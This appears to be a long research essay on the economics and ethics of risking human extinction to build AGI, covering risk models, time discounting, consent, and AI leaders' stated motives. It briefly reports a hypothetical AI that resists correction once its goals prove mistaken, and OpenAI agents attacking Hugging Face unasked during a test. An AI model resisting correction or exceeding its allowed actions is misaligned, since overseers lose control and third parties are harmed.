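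Nobody has measured γ for the people who run AI companies, and the formula leaves out status, power and the wish to win. Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, that if the entrepreneurs designing AI are very tolerant of risk, they may take gambles the average person would not, but this is a conjecture about their preferences.

A builder who puts poor people alive today first might still accept a risk for the sake of abundance that would be foolish for the builder alone. With a γ of 2, the highest risk worth taking for infinite consumption in the now-or-never choice is 1/(7*c*), where *c* is a person's current consumption as a multiple of the American average. The acceptable risk therefore rises as consumption falls, reaching 57% for someone living on a quarter of that average.

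However, the formula fails for the very poorest. It gives a negative utility for consumption below a seventh of the American level, about $5,700 a year, which would mean that a large share of humanity would be better off dead. The formula comes from American data and should not be used to decide how much risk the poor would want. A builder with this motive also needs reason to think that the new wealth would reach the poor.

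### Growth without AI, and pauses

Jones's simple model assumes no growth once the AI is turned off, which makes AI look better than it should. Houlden (2024), in *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, lets consumption grow at 2% a year without AI and spreads the risk over time. With almost log utility, 10% growth with AI and a 1% yearly risk, the 2% growth shortens the optimal time to run the AI from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total risk from about 31% to 14%. If AI brings 30% growth, the optimal time changes less, because 2% is small by comparison.

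Houlden then asks whether to pause before running the AI. Suppose AI would bring 30% growth, and a six-month pause lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause helps only if γ is low and either the planner discounts the future lightly or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%. Otherwise the loss from delayed growth outweighs the gain in safety. At best, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27%, while the typical loss is about 0.4%.

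When planners can choose how long to pause, and each year of pausing lowers the yearly risk by 10%, a five-year pause cuts that risk to 0.6% and a 13-year pause cuts it to 0.27%. Planners with low γ chose these long pauses. In Houlden's original results, by contrast, the more risk-averse planners chose no pause at all, which was odd because they dislike the danger most.

In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind this part of the post (Table 4). The program had stopped at a local optimum instead of the best choice overall. The corrected code finds that a pause is worthwhile in two cases where the table shows no pause, most likely those with a γ of 2 and 3. Houlden left the old table in place, so it is not good evidence that cautious people have nothing to gain from a pause.

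### A planner who accepts almost no risk

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026, first published in 2025) get much lower figures than Jones. They compare a world where people stay in charge and consumption grows at 1.75% a year with one where AI takes over all the important decisions. Growth might reach 30% if the AI has the right goals, but everybody dies at once if it has the wrong ones. With a discount rate of 3% and a γ of 1.5, which they consider realistic, the planner should build only if the risk of extinction is below 0.28%. With log utility the limit is about 45%.

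The 0.28% depends on an assumption about the value of life that is hard to defend. The model measures consumption in multiples of a subsistence level, and the published results correspond to present consumption of about 47,000 times that level. Utility is then so close to its ceiling that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's 6. With Jones's value and everything else unchanged, the planner would accept a risk of about 16%.

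Growiec and Prettner note that Altman, Amodei and Musk have given p(doom) figures of roughly 10% to 25% and carry on building. This looks reckless if the limit on acceptable risk is 0.28%, but some of those figures would be acceptable if the limit is 16%, and all of them would be if it is 45%. So a builder's stated p(doom) doesn't show that their preferences are unusual unless we also know how much they value a year of life and a great deal of extra wealth.

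Growiec and Prettner write that a few political leaders or company heads will probably decide whether to deploy such an AI, and that these people's public appearances and careers suggest "exceptionally low aversion to existential risk". They offer no measurements of this aversion. They add that competition might force someone more cautious to deploy the AI too.

Unlike Jones, they also consider dangers that come later. An AI may start with good goals and then resist correction when people discover a mistake in them. If extinction is certain but delayed, the planner with a γ of 1.5 accepts the AI only if the delay is at least 196 years.

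The planner with log utility would accept a 45% risk if the only alternative were no AI, but would still give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. He finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. A purely selfish builder with ordinary preferences should therefore want a lot of safety research.

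All these models assume that a misaligned superintelligence would be a catastrophe. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that they ignore the superintelligence's incentives, which might lead it to help people or harm them.

### People who expect extinction

People who already expect humanity to die out may make the trade differently. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, separate two reasons for impatience: a yearly chance *m* that a person dies and a yearly chance *M* that everyone does. Selfish people do not care how they die, so they multiply the value of each later year by (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*). People who care about their descendants as much as themselves can ignore *m* if the population is stable, because children replace those who die. They still multiply by (1 − *M*), because extinction leaves no descendants.

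Expecting extinction therefore makes altruists, as well as egoists, impatient. Altruists value a benefit 30 years away at 74% of its worth today if *M* is 1%, and at 21% if *M* is 5%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the greater the threat seems, the less people will invest in preventing it. They offer this as one explanation for the neglect of risks from AI, pandemics and climate change.

They make one exception, for people who believe that a particular measure will work. The exception is large, because few people would pay for a measure they thought useless. But the paradox still holds when a measure removes only part of the danger. If the yearly risk is a constant *M*, humanity can expect to last about 1/*M* years. Cutting the risk from 2% to 1% adds 50 years, while cutting it from 10% to 9% adds only about one. A builder who thinks that rivals will probably destroy the world anyway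 therefore has little reason to make sacrifices for a small improvement in safety.

The same belief can make building AGI look better. In Jones's second model, with a γ of 2, a yearly extinction risk of 2% from other causes raises the break-even risk for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 9.5%. If AGI would also remove that other risk, the break-even risk rises to about 55%. The argument depends on how large the other dangers are. Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)*, think they are orders of magnitude smaller than the danger from misaligned AI, and that AI could also make them worse by helping people design deadly pathogens.

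Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, criticize models in which halting technological progress carries no risk. If a dangerous technology already exists, faster progress can reduce the total danger by bringing safety technology sooner and by making people rich enough to pay for it. They find that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may be high. This gives even a very cautious planner a reason to develop technology, though it does not show that AGI in particular is worth its risks.

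Competition can also lead firms to take the risk of building AGI without any unusual hopes for it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. An executive in such a race might keep building at a risk well above their own break-even point. Jones's rule assumes a planner with no rivals, so we can't use it to infer that executive's preferences from the decision to build.

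## Whether giving little weight to future generations is a legitimate preference

A builder who accepts a high chance of extinction may care little about people not yet born. That would be a preference, not a mistake about the danger, which leaves the ethical question of whether anyone may give future people so little weight. Economists and philosophers have debated this for about a century, mostly in discussions of savings and climate change.

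Caring little about the future can mean three things. A person may care less about their own life at the age of 300 than about next year. They may care less about other people's welfare the later it comes, so that a death in 2126 matters less than a death in 2026. Or they may take the person-affecting view, on which it is not a loss if people who would have been born later never exist. Someone who holds that view need not discount time, and can care as much about a living child's welfare in 2100 as about that child's welfare today.

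Bostrom's 97% figure for acceptable risk assumes the person-affecting view and no discounting. Discounting one's own later years at 3% cuts it to 44%. Counting future people as well, at the same discount rate, leaves it at 44% if AGI would not change the number of births, because in his model each newborn stands to gain and lose exactly as much as a living person. Impatience alone therefore cannot explain why someone would accept a very high risk for a longer life.

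### Discounting one's own later years

Few people object when individuals are impatient on their own behalf. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across generations* (2019) defends this impatience with preference utilitarianism, the theory that we should satisfy people's preferences whatever they are. Under this theory, a preference for earlier benefits counts even if it has no deeper justification, just as caring about a basketball team does. The defence does not carry over to generations, because the person who prefers the earlier benefit is not the person who loses the later one.

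Some philosophers also argue that it is rational to care less about one's own distant future. People lose memories, plans and traits over the decades, so in a sense less of the original person is left to enjoy it. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, considers this the best available justification, but argues that its standard version supports only a form of discounting that others could exploit. If the justification works, a 40-year-old should accept less risk for the sake of radical life extension, because the person they would be at 1,000 may have almost nothing in common with them.

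### Discounting other people's welfare

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save, and refused to give later enjoyments less weight than earlier ones. He called doing so "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to "weakness of the imagination". He calculated that at a discount rate of three quarters of a percent a year, an enjoyment a century away would count for half as much as the same enjoyment today.

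Three years earlier, Ramsey had told a private discussion society in Cambridge that the end of the world was so far off that "its present value at compound interest is almost nothing". In *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, Dasgupta (2023) finds convincing the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey was giving his personal discount rate in the talk and discussing the rate for a whole society in the paper. On that reading, a person can personally care little about the far future and still think it wrong to impose that attitude on everybody.

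Parfit (1983), in *Energy policy and the further future*, argues that distance in time has no moral importance of its own. It often accompanies things that do matter, since remote effects are less certain, money invested now will grow, and later generations may be richer. But those reasons do not justify one uniform discount. We should count an unlikely event for less because it is unlikely, whatever its date. The argument from investment fails for goods such as health, which cannot be invested for a return. For AI, this means that the chance of humanity dying out anyway should affect our estimate of how likely future people are to exist, but is no reason to care less about them.

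Discounting by date also gives less weight to younger people who are already alive. Crooked Timber's *"Future generations" are already here* (2012) gives the example of a 3% discount rate with 25 years between generations, under which a policy values the lifetime welfare of people over 50 twice as highly as their children's and four times as highly as their grandchildren's. The person-affecting view avoids this because it counts every living person equally.

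The best-known defence of discounting appeals to partiality. Parents may put their own children ahead of strangers, so perhaps a generation may put its children ahead of remote descendants. The economist Nicholas Stern called this the "only ethical argument for positive δ that has some traction", where δ is the rate of pure time preference. In *The only ethical argument for positive δ*, Mogensen (2022) defends a version he calls discounting for kinship, though he acknowledges that most moral philosophers favour a rate of zero. He admits that the idea has limitations, but thinks they largely disappear when the global community decides as a whole, as it does about climate change. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference for Wellbeing*, also argue that moral concern should decline over time, partly because of special duties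 to people close to us.

These arguments give builders limited support. Even if you may help your own children first, it isn't obvious that you may endanger other people's grandchildren. Mogensen's defence is also strongest when humanity decides together, whereas a handful of companies are deciding about AGI.

### People who would never exist

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are in favour of making people happy but "neutral about making happy people". Thornley, in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, turns this into a principle: if all else is equal, we may create people who would have good lives, but we don't have to. If a couple decides against having a child who would have been happy, nobody exists who is worse off. But that child's life could have contained the joy, knowledge, achievement and love that make our own lives valuable. Both intuitions are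 strong, and serious philosophers hold each of them. However, people usually test the principle on one extra child, which is very different from a case where no more children are ever born.

Giving little weight to future generations is not in itself selfish, because a person can do so and still weigh all eight billion living people equally. In Bostrom's simplest model, an egoist and an altruist who counts only living people have the same break-even risk, 97%, because everyone gains the same amount. A high break-even risk therefore doesn't prove that a builder is thinking only of himself.

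The view also leaves out people who will be alive on launch day. During an 11-year wait, more than a billion children would be born, and a failed launch would kill them too. Bostrom's calculations exclude them because they do not exist yet. If we counted everyone alive at the launch, most of the loss from waiting would disappear, since newborns who could gain the same 1,400 years would replace the people who died in the meantime. Much of the case for hurrying depends on this exclusion, which many people who say they care only about "people alive today" may not have noticed.

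### Safety first in 2003, high risk in 2026

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) reached a very different conclusion from that of his 2026 paper. On his most conservative estimate, every second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. Yet he concluded that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's priority "number one, two, three and four", because delay loses only a sliver of a future that could last billions of years, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, one percentage point of extinction risk is as bad as ten million years of delay.

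We can calculate the same exchange rate between delay and risk from the 2026 paper. At a 20% risk, launching now gives people 1,120 expected years of life. Waiting a year reduces that by 2.5%, or 28 years, but adds the year they live through while waiting, for a net loss of 27. Cutting the risk by one percentage point adds 14 years. A one-point cut therefore justifies about six months of delay, compared with ten million years in 2003.

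Bostrom's 2026 paper is consistent with his 2003 paper and supplies models for a case he sketched there. In 2003 he argued that utilitarians who take the person-affecting view should emphasise speed, because they must weigh people dying of old age against people dying in a catastrophe. He thought there was at least a 1% chance that some people then alive would survive to enjoy the far future, and that even so small a chance could be worth a great deal.

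Bostrom chose a different view to work out this time. In his preface to the forum version, he says he had planned to analyse the impersonal view as well, and that this work "might never get done". Häggström, the mathematician who called the paper's accelerationism abhorrent, holds him responsible for that choice because policymakers may read the half he has written.

### How concern for posterity lowers the break-even risk

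Between these extremes lie people who care about future generations to some degree. Suppose extinction costs each living person *F* life-years' worth of concern for posterity, on top of the 40 years of their own life. If later generations would live just as long and as well without AGI, the gain from a good launch is still 1,360 years and the loss is now 40 + *F*, so the break-even risk is

*p\** = 1,360 / (1,400 + *F*).

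It is 97% when *F* is zero and 50% when *F* is 1,320, which is roughly the lifetimes of 16 or 17 people.

One way to derive *F* is to assume that every future generation is as large as today's population and lives for 80 years, and that a person gives each generation a fraction *w* of the weight of the one before it. Then *F* = 80(*w* + *w*² + *w*³ + …) = 80*w*/(1 − *w*). The last row of the table counts everybody equally and uses Bostrom's estimate that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, cited in Häggström's *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). That is 1.25 million for each person alive now. The final column adds *F* to Bostrom's timing model, with a 20% starting risk and safety progress of 10% a year.

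| Weight of each generation relative to the last | *F* | Break-even risk, now or never | Best wait before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (person-affecting view) | 0 | 97% | 8 months |
| Half | 80 | 92% | 1.1 years |
| 90% | 720 | 64% | 4.3 years |
| 99% | 7,920 | 15% | 21 years |
| Equal, 10¹⁶ future people | 100 million | 0.0014% | 137 years |

How much a builder's concern for future generations affects the now-or-never choice depends on how fast that concern fades. If it halves with each generation, the choice barely changes, but if it fades by only 1% a generation, the choice changes completely.

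The bottom rows exaggerate the effect because they assume that posterity is safe without AGI and has nothing to gain from it. Suppose humanity would otherwise survive with probability *s*, and a good AGI would make survival certain. Then

*p\** = 1 − (40 + *sF*)/(1,400 + *F*),

and for a very large *F* this approaches 1 − *s*. A person who cares enormously about posterity, and who gives humanity a 10% chance of destroying itself without AGI, could accept a risk of about 10%. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reasons along these lines. He calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2% because he thinks AI might save humanity from other dangers. But these figures are for a choice between now and never. If waiting makes AGI safer, somebody with a very large *F* should still wait.

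### The dispute over Bostrom's premise

The 2026 paper prompted a long argument in the comments on Bostrom's LessWrong post. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the calculation ignores what living people want. They want their children to have happy lives, they don't want the world to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand. People can want these things without holding the impersonal view. If a living person would hate to see humanity end, *F* is above zero even for someone who counts only the living, because extinction would thwart that person's wish.

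Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes. He answered that caring about one's children is a reason to launch later, but caring about one's parents is a reason to launch sooner, and his paper suggests that the two come to "roughly a wash". That may be true of the world's population on average, but it need not be true of a builder who has small children and whose parents are dead, and it does not cover grandchildren who have not been born. Bostrom said that the wish for the world not to end belongs in the impersonal analysis that he had set aside.

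Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was much harsher. He compared the premise to advising someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't mind killing others to avoid it, and called that goal "deeply sociopathic". Another commenter thought this unfair, because many people who devote their lives to helping others sincerely hold person-affecting views and find it far from obvious that altruism means creating new happy people while existing people suffer.

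Habryka's better argument was that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on very faint hopes of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. The now-or-never model supports him surprisingly well, since in it even a 1% chance of living 1,400 years justifies a 25% risk of killing everybody.

Defenders of the premise answered that people's behaviour shows little concern for the distant future. They cited falling birth rates across the world, political debate that is nearly all about the living, and emissions that keep rising despite decades of climate debate. One concluded that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, so a calculation that counts only living people comes close to what they want. Bostrom made a similar point about voters and governments. Habryka replied that governments plan climate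 policy decades ahead and nuclear waste storage centuries ahead. Bostrom countered that they spend far less on such things than on amenities for current citizens, and leave large debts to the next generation.

Habryka's comment about climate policy and nuclear waste also included a cleaner test, in which everybody becomes infertile but otherwise lives happily until they die. He was confident that practically any elected politician would call this a catastrophe. Nobody alive dies sooner in this example, so any horror people feel at it is concern for future generations, which *F* measures. Low birth rates are weaker evidence because they show how many children people want to raise themselves, and a person who wants none may still be appalled if no more children were born anywhere.

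Nobody in the exchange claimed that people care equally about all future generations. Habryka said that they don't, but argued that caring less is very different from not caring about extinction at all. The defenders' evidence suggests that *F* is modest, and a modest *F* still leaves a high break-even risk in the now-or-never choice. Settling the matter would require a good measurement of *F*.

Bostrom's main defence was that he had always meant the person-affecting view as one component of a fuller view, and would not endorse it all things considered. He also sees it as one caucus in a "moral parliament", a device for people who are unsure which ethical theory is right. Each theory gets seats according to how plausible it seems, and the delegates bargain. Averaging the theories instead would leave the person-affecting view with almost no influence. At even odds between the first and last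 rows of the table, *F* would be 50 million and the break-even risk about 0.003%.

Working out what follows from one theory is normal practice in philosophy. But Habryka was right that the paper often leaves out the condition. It calls surgery the appropriate analogy for superintelligence without saying in that sentence that this holds only if the loss of future generations doesn't count. Kulveit expected people to quote the striking phrases and forget the conditions. A builder who appeals to the paper relies on that premise as well as the arithmetic, and the paper's author does not accept the premise as a complete ethics.

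### Acting on the preference for everybody

Suppose a builder has thought all this through, sincerely holds the person-affecting view and accepts a 25% risk. That risk also falls on eight billion other people, most of whom nobody has asked for consent. Häggström's 2025 paper begins with a taxi approaching a bridge that has started to lift. The driver asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. They would say no, but he at least asks them. Häggström writes that Altman has asked very few people or none for permission to risk their lives.

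The comparison is weaker for the benefits, since a cure for ageing is worth far more than five minutes, as Häggström concedes about the benefits of AI in general. His point about permission still holds, because a passenger may refuse a good bet as well as a bad one.

Häggström considers whether medicine's strict rule of informed consent could apply to AI and concludes that it fits badly. Giving a veto to everyone affected would block all large engineering projects and stop the technological progress that made the world rich, but anyone without a veto would bear the risk without having consented. He asks instead for democratic consent from the whole population, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. He wrote that neither condition held in 2025. In his 2026 response to Bostrom, he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree,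 and calls it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent.

Bostrom's surgery analogy illustrates the problem. A patient with heart disease may choose a dangerous operation because the life at risk is their own, but a surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the operation would add decades of life on average. AGI would also be a single operation on everyone at once, whether they are 20 or 80, healthy or dying, and whatever their own break-even risks. Kulveit complained that the analogy leaves out the patient's wishes and lets a utilitarian planner decide the timing. Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that analysing the trade-offs can inform that decision without settling who should make it.

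That is a fair account of what an analyst does, but a builder who launches is no longer only advising. Deciding for other people is also hard to do well. Bostrom cites a study by Joel Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people appointed to decide for them systematically underestimated the patients' unwillingness to trade time away. Bostrom uses the study to show that old people value their remaining years. It also shows that stand-ins who know a patient personally can misjudge what risks and sacrifices the patient would accept, and builders know almost none of the people they would be deciding for.

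A builder might say that people would agree if they understood the benefits. Häggström rejects this as a kind of paternalism, though he does not reject all paternalism. He expects that the average person, asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, would think the question was mad.

The problem is worse when several builders each act on a private threshold, because the risks accumulate. Häggström points out that if Altman is allowed to release one model at a 2% risk of extinction, the same allowance would seem to apply to his next model and to his competitors' models. After 35 such releases, humanity would probably be extinct.

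### Deaths during a delay

Defenders of an early launch reply that delay also kills people who never agreed to it. If governments postpone AGI from 2030 to 2035, a cancer patient it would have cured in 2030 dies because of other people's decision. About 0.8% of people die every year. If AGI would have prevented all those deaths, a pause that lowers the risk of extinction by less than 0.8 percentage points a year loses more of the people now alive than it saves.

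The usual defence of slowing AGI development is that harming people differs from failing to save them. A factory that gives its neighbours cancer owes them compensation, while a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure owes the patients nothing. This defence works for a company that chooses to slow down. It works less well for a government that forbids others to continue, which is closer to stopping a surgeon from operating. But AGI development could harm people who never agreed to the risk, so the government would be stopping a surgeon from operating on everyone, including patients who had refused.

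Habryka has a different objection to counting deaths this way. A society that accepted a 1% risk of extinction every year to avoid such delays would have only a 37% chance of lasting a century. One reply is that this trade would not recur, because a successful AGI would end most of the deaths that justify it. That is plausible if AGI cures ageing, but much less so if it cures only some diseases.

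Voters who come to regret a pause can end it, though too late for those who died in the meantime, whereas nobody would be left to change course after a launch that caused extinction. This difference favours waiting while people are still deciding, but a government must still ask them. A long pause would deprive many old and sick people of their only chance of treatment, so a government that imposes one needs their consent too.

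## What builders have said and done about longer life and abundance

The complaint that delay kills people is older than today's AI companies. In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, wrote an online essay called *Staring into the Singularity* that listed things he could no longer put up with, including old age and 150,000 deaths a day. By the singularity he meant the time when minds smarter than ours take over the work of progress, and he wanted people to bring it about as fast as they could because he thought such minds would solve the problems we had failed to solve. Many transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome ageing and other limits of the human body, felt the same.

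Yudkowsky dropped the argument in the early 2000s. He had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and do it, but came to believe it would pursue whatever goals it ended up with. He is now one of the best-known opponents of AI development and wants an international ban on superintelligence. The change in his estimate of the danger was enough to reverse his view on speed, though he never stopped wanting an end to ageing and death.

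The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who was born in 1948 and joined Google in 2012, published a health book in 2004 with the subtitle *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*. He expects human-level AI by 2029 and, soon afterwards, medicine that adds more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. He has also arranged for cryonic preservation in case he dies first. He openly wants AGI mainly in time to save himself, though he also hopes AI can recreate something of his father, who died in 1970, from the papers his father left. He doesn't present this as a gamble, because he thinks AI will probably go well.

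### Amodei

Amodei's hopes began with his father's death in 2006 from a rare illness. The illness killed half its patients at the time, but within four years doctors could cure 95% of them. Big Technology reports that after his father died, Amodei switched his graduate studies at Princeton from theoretical physics to biology. Later, at Stanford, he studied proteins in and around tumours and decided that understanding biology would take hundreds or thousands of researchers. AI seemed to him the only technology that could do the work of so many people, and in 2014 he joined the AI team at the Chinese company Baidu.

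Amodei changed fields eight years before he worked in AI and about fifteen before he had an AI company to promote, so he is unlikely to have invented this motive for publicity. A former girlfriend gave Big Technology a similar account of how his father's death shaped his life. However, his desire for faster medicine doesn't show how much risk he would take to get it. AGI can no longer help his father, but the loss gave Amodei a vivid sense of how a few years' delay in medical progress can harm other families.

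Amodei also has a personal stake in the benefits he predicts for everyone. In his September 2026 essay, he mentioned that he had survived an early-stage cancer that would not have been treatable fifty years earlier. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he recalled wanting better treatments for diseases "which had affected my family and me".

Amodei made his most detailed predictions in October 2024, in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He argued that perhaps one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, and many could have come much earlier. Biologists knew of the bacterial system behind CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. He concluded that a shortage of talent limits progress, and that millions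 of AI systems cleverer than Nobel laureates could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of medical progress into 5 to 10. He doubted that they could fit a century into one year, because experiments on cells and animals and clinical trials take time however clever the scientist is.

He also predicted that the human lifespan would reach about 150. Life expectancy roughly doubled in the twentieth century, from 40 to 75, and he supposed that another century's worth of progress would double it again. After that, he thought people might reach "escape velocity", where medicine improves fast enough that most people alive today could live as long as they want, though he saw no guarantee that biology allows it.

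The prediction about lifespan is much weaker than the ones about disease. Amodei acknowledged that most of the twentieth century's gain in life expectancy came from preventing early deaths, many in childhood, and that slowing ageing is a different task. He still extrapolated from that gain, and also cited drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50% and turtles that live for 200 years. He called his whole list of predictions guesses made without a rigorous method.

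Amodei has since become less guarded. In 2024 he counted the 5 to 10 years from the arrival of very powerful AI, and he expected some rare cancers to persist and existing damage from Alzheimer's to be hard to reverse. In a clip quoted in Reece's blog post *Disease relics* (2026), he predicts that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. He may think the 5 to 10 years have already started, but the clip omits his earlier caveats, and someone who heard only the clip would overestimate how much he claimed in 2024.

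In the 2024 essay, Amodei also wrote that benefiting personally "will certainly be amazing", but that seeing long-held ideals come true would move people to tears. That is the closest he comes there to naming a selfish stake, and he ranks it below an unselfish one.

Amodei worries that the wealth AI creates will reach too few people. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he imagined AI creating personal fortunes in the trillions of dollars and called for progressive taxation. He also wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. This suggests that they are not building AI to get richer, although the pledge would barely affect their comfort, since a founder with $10 billion would still have $2 billion.

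### Altman

Altman has shown his interest in longevity more through investments than through statements. MIT Technology Review reported in 2023 that he had invested $180 million in Retro Biosciences, a company that aims to add ten healthy years to the human lifespan. He put another $375 million into Helion, which is trying to build fusion power plants, and told the magazine that the two investments had taken essentially all his liquid wealth. Few people would invest that much in outcomes they didn't hope for. Retro's treatments, if they work, would help people in general, including him.

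Altman's place on the waiting list of Nectome is a more personal piece of evidence, because only he could benefit from it. The start-up was developing a way to embalm the brains of dying people so well that future technology might recover their minds, and the procedure would kill the customer. MIT Technology Review reported in 2018 that he was one of 25 people who had paid a refundable $10,000 deposit, and that he assumed his mind would one day be uploaded to a computer.

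Yet Altman has also said publicly that he has no interest in living forever and only wants to add ten years of good health. The deposit might prove this false, as some people think, but $10,000 is a trivial sum for him, and Nectome had taken part in Y Combinator, the start-up programme he ran at the time. He may have wanted to encourage a young company, or to keep the option of brain preservation open at little cost. Like cryonics, brain preservation would give him less reason to hurry AGI.

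The risk a builder should accept depends greatly on whether he wants ten more years of life or many centuries. The next table applies Bostrom's formulas to several such hopes for someone with 40 years left to live. It assumes a starting risk of 20%, safety progress of 10% a year, and no improvement in quality of life. The first row uses the common estimate that curing all cancer would add about three years to life expectancy.

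| What the person hopes for | Years left after a good launch | Break-even risk, now or never | Best wait before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cure for all cancer | 43 | 7% | 26 years |
| Ten more healthy years, Altman's stated aim | 50 | 20% | 16 years |
| A lifespan of 150, Amodei's 2024 guess, at age 43 | 107 | 63% | 4.8 years |
| An end to ageing, as Bostrom assumes | 1,400 | 97% | 8 months |

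If Altman means what he says about ten years, wanting a longer life gives him no reason to rush. The same figures apply to an altruist who counts everyone alive today, if everyone gains equally. Builders talk in public mainly about curing diseases, but only the more radical hopes in the bottom rows would justify a high risk.

OpenAI has also worked on ageing, building a specialised model with Retro to redesign the proteins that turn ordinary cells into stem cells. Altman could gain from such work as a patient and as a shareholder, though OpenAI said his other investments do not influence its decisions. The work also shows that AI well short of superintelligence can contribute to longevity research.

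He also helped fund an American experiment that gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, partly to learn how people might live if AI took over much of the work. He wouldn't need such payments himself, so his concern here is for other people.

### Hassabis and Musk

Hassabis talks about ending disease for humanity as a whole, and does not usually connect this hope to his own health or his family's. He shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and in 2021 he founded Isomorphic Labs to design drugs with such tools. He told the American television programme *60 Minutes* in 2025 that curing all disease might be possible within about a decade.

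Hassabis told the Guardian the same year that, if he had had his way, AI would have stayed in the laboratory for longer and scientists would have done more work like AlphaFold, perhaps curing cancer. He evidently sees no conflict between wanting cures and wanting general-purpose AI to arrive later. Amodei disagrees about the method. His 2024 essay rejects the idea of AI as a mere tool for analysing data and describes a virtual biologist that designs experiments, runs them and invents new techniques. People could have many of the cures with little of the danger if Hassabis is right, but if Amodei is right, the cures he hopes for need something close to AGI, and anyone who wants them soon has to accept some of its risk.

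Musk, the builder who talks most about abundance, told The Economist that "Money won't matter in 2036", because robots will make goods extremely cheap and governments will pay everyone a generous income. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind doubts that anyone can predict such things, and wants to ensure that the benefits do not flow only to the few people who run AI companies (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*).

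Musk told Insider in 2022 that people should not try to live for a very long time. He said most people never change their minds, so society would stagnate if they didn't die. He does want to be alive to see AGI, even if it goes badly, but that is different from hoping for a longer life.

Musk has also come closer than the others to saying that the benefits justify the risk. At a conference in March 2024 he put the chance that AI ends humanity at perhaps 10% or 20%, and added that "the probable positive scenario outweighs the negative scenario". He may have meant that the good outcome is worth the gamble, which at a 20% risk implies that he values the gain at more than a quarter of the loss. Or he may have meant only that the good outcome is more likely, which restates his estimate.

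Amodei objects to the question of how much risk to accept. In the second of his 2026 essays on pacing, he rejected the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology. This is a good reason to spend money and time on safety. But some risk will remain when a company decides to launch, and somebody will have to judge whether the benefits are worth it.

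### The calls to slow down

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build the technology almost as fast, and if every democracy did so, authoritarian countries would carry on. He thought AI could be slowed slightly at most, if democracies denied China advanced chips and used the resulting lead to build more carefully.

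By September he had changed his mind and was calling on the industry to slow down, because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and because OpenAI's agents had attacked the website Hugging Face during a test, which nobody had asked them to do. He also thought that extra time had become more useful. A pause in 2023 would have made little sense, he wrote, because studying that period's models to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Bostrom similarly argues for moving quickly at first and pausing late, when researchers have powerful systems to examine.

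Amodei had written in January that stronger measures might become justified if better evidence of danger appeared, and by his account it did. Nothing in this change suggests that he cared less about medicine. He would still limit any slowdown to the lead American companies have over Chinese ones.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. on Saturday 12 September and that the other leaders backed him within hours. Musk wrote an hour later that "Dario is right", and Altman agreed at 12:30. That evening, Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

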